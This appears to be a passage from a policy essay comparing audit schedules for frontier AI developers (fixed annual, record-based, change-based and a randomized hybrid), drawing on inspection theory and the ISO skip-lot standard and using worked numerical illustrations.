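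Solan and Zhao explain that a firm's choice to comply depends only on the difference between what happens if an inspector finds it complying and what happens if she finds it violating. A firm would get a reward for going unchecked whether or not it complied, so the reward would give it no reason to comply. Taking tokens from a firm that nobody checked therefore doesn't weaken its reason to comply, though it looks unfair.

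In one example, the scheme allows violations worth 0.36 in total, counting later ones for less, compared with about 7.5 under the best of the simpler three-group schemes of Greenberg's type. But its final reward is a period in which the inspector deliberately leaves the firm alone and the firm violates the rules. A regulator of frontier AI could borrow the rule on credit, but would have to reward a good record with lower costs and less disruption instead.

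Two more of the skip-lot standard's rules on credit would suit AI audits. First, when a supplier resubmits a rejected lot, the results do not count toward qualification. An audit that a developer passes only on the second attempt, after correcting what the auditor found, should not count as clean either. Second, a good result adds 3 points under reduced inspection and 5 under normal inspection, because a smaller sample is weaker evidence. For the same reason, a narrow audit should earn less credit than a full one.

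These rules should all be in a public schedule, so that nobody mistakes a planned gap between audits for a failure by the auditor. The schedule can state the chance of an audit without revealing the result of the draw.

### When the record should start again

ISO requires that a supplier has had no change that might adversely affect quality. For a frontier developer, at least four kinds of event could make earlier audits a poor guide:

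- **A much larger training run.** A rule could apply to any run that uses, say, ten times as much computing power as the largest one auditors have examined. Developers might stay just below such a line or improve a model by other means, so a large jump in measured abilities should count too.
- **A serious incident.** To avoid discouraging developers from searching, an audit of the controls that failed may be enough when a developer finds and promptly reports its own incident. A full reset suits incidents that it hid or that outsiders discovered.
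- **A new framework.** Only the credit for the changed parts should lapse, because a full reset would punish companies for making their rules stricter.
- **New leadership.** The departure of the people who could stop a release should count, as well as a merger or a new chief executive.

Frequent resets would keep most developers on annual audits. Suppose a developer needs three years without a reset to qualify for fewer audits. If resets have a 20 percent chance of occurring each year, the developer has a 51 percent chance of getting through those three years. If the yearly chance is 50 percent, that falls to 12.5 percent. Keeping most developers on annual audits would be right if the resets mark real changes in risk, but a regulator should not then advertise the taper as a large saving.

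### Narrower audits instead of fewer

A taper can reduce how much auditors examine at each visit without reducing the number of visits. Suppose a full audit covers 50 controls, of which 20 guard against catastrophic harm and 30 are routine. Each year, auditors could examine all 20 critical controls and 10 of the routine ones, chosen at random after the year ends.

This narrower annual audit reduces the number of checks by 40 percent, while a full audit in one year out of three would reduce it by 67 percent. Routine controls would have the same one in three chance of being checked in a given year under either schedule, but the narrower audit would cover critical controls every year instead of one year in three. It also keeps auditors familiar with the company's systems and gives employees a yearly chance to talk to the auditors.

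Costs would fall by less than 40 percent, because some of them do not depend on an audit's breadth. Auditors would also need permission to go further when something looks wrong. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge. Without that freedom, a narrow audit could become a checklist.

The best parts of an audit to taper first are those that change slowly, offer little gain from cheating and leave records that a later auditor can examine. Staff training, version control of policy documents and routine sorting of user feedback probably qualify. So do regular meetings to review threats, as long as auditors occasionally check that the meetings had some effect.

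The last audits to taper, if they taper at all, should be those of release decisions, tests for dangerous abilities, the security of model weights and the internal use of unreleased models. These change with each model, and a developer can gain a great deal by breaking a promise about them. Audits of how a developer allocates computing power should also be among the last to taper, because they could reveal an undisclosed training run.

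### Four schedules over six years

The following illustration compares four ways to schedule full audits:

- **Fixed annual:** an audit at the end of every year.
- **Record-based:** annual audits until three are clean, then one every third year.
- **Change-based:** an audit at the end of the first year, and after that only within three months of a major change.
- **Hybrid:** annual audits until three are clean, then the yearly draw described above, with a floor of 0.5. A major change brings an audit within three months and a return to annual audits.

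Every audit is clean and examines the preceding 12 months. At the end of March in year 5, the developer completes a training run ten times larger than any before it. The figures follow from the dates:

1. Under the fixed schedule, there are six audits, 12 months apart. The first one after the new model comes in December of year 5, nine months later.
2. Under the record-based schedule, audits take place in December of years 1, 2, 3 and 6. The longest gap is 36 months, and the new model waits 21 months.
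3. Under the change-based schedule, audits take place in December of year 1 and June of year 5, 42 months apart. The new model waits three months.
4. Under the hybrid, audits take place in December of years 1, 2 and 3, with an even chance of one in year 4, and then in June of years 5 and 6. The average number is 3 + 0.5 + 2 = 5.5. If the draw in year 4 goes against an audit, the longest gap is 18 months.

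| Schedule | Audits | Longest gap | Wait after the new model | Lowest chance that auditors examine a given month before the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed annual | 6 | 12 months | 9 months | 100% |
| Record-based | 4 | 36 months | 21 months | 0% |
| Change-based | 2 | 42 months | 3 months | 0% |
| Hybrid | 5.5 on average | 18 months at most | 3 months | 50% |

The record-based and change-based schedules are risky in this form because each has long periods that no auditor examines (last column), and the developer can tell in advance when they will be. The hybrid responds to the new model six months sooner than annual audits but saves only half an audit in six years.

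How much the hybrid saves depends on how often major changes occur.

| Schedule | Audits with no major change | Audits with one | Audits with one every year from year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed annual | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Record-based | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Change-based | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Hybrid | 4.9 on average | 5.5 on average | 6 |

If there is no major change, the hybrid schedule has a 1/2, 3/4 and 5/8 chance of an audit in years 4, 5 and 6 respectively, which gives the average of 4.9 audits. If there is a major change every year, the hybrid and change-based schedules both require as many audits as the fixed one.

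A supporter of fixed annual audits would point out that anyone can notice a missed audit, and that officials don't have to judge what counts as a clean record or a major change. Varas and colleagues cite a similar rule for US aircraft, which need an inspection every 12 months to fly legally. The case for this schedule assumes that there are enough auditors to keep visiting reliable developers, and that waiting up to a year to examine a new model is acceptable.

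One argument for auditing developers with a clean record less often is that auditors are scarce, and their time could go to developers without one. The later audit could also cover all three years, which would close part of the gap in coverage. But supporters have to assume that a developer that complied under annual audits will also comply under less frequent ones, and annual audits cannot test that.

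The argument for auditing after changes is that most new danger comes with new models, so each new model should prompt an audit. This works if outsiders learn of every important change promptly and little goes wrong between changes. Neither is safe to assume, because a developer can train and use a model internally without announcing it, or let a safety team shrink gradually.

A supporter of the hybrid would answer that records and reported changes are both unreliable, so the schedule should not depend entirely on either. But the hybrid is complex to administer. Officials have to run the draws, define the resets and settle disputes about them, and they need auditors who can start within three months. A small state agency might do this so badly that a plain annual rule would work better.

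The choice between the hybrid and annual audits depends mostly on the pace of change. If a developer goes several years without a major change, the hybrid can save about one audit in five. OpenAI raised its rating of its models' cyber abilities by a whole risk level in eight months, so the column with a major change every year is probably more realistic for now. At that pace the hybrid saves no audits, but auditors arrive three months after a new model instead of nine under the annual schedule.
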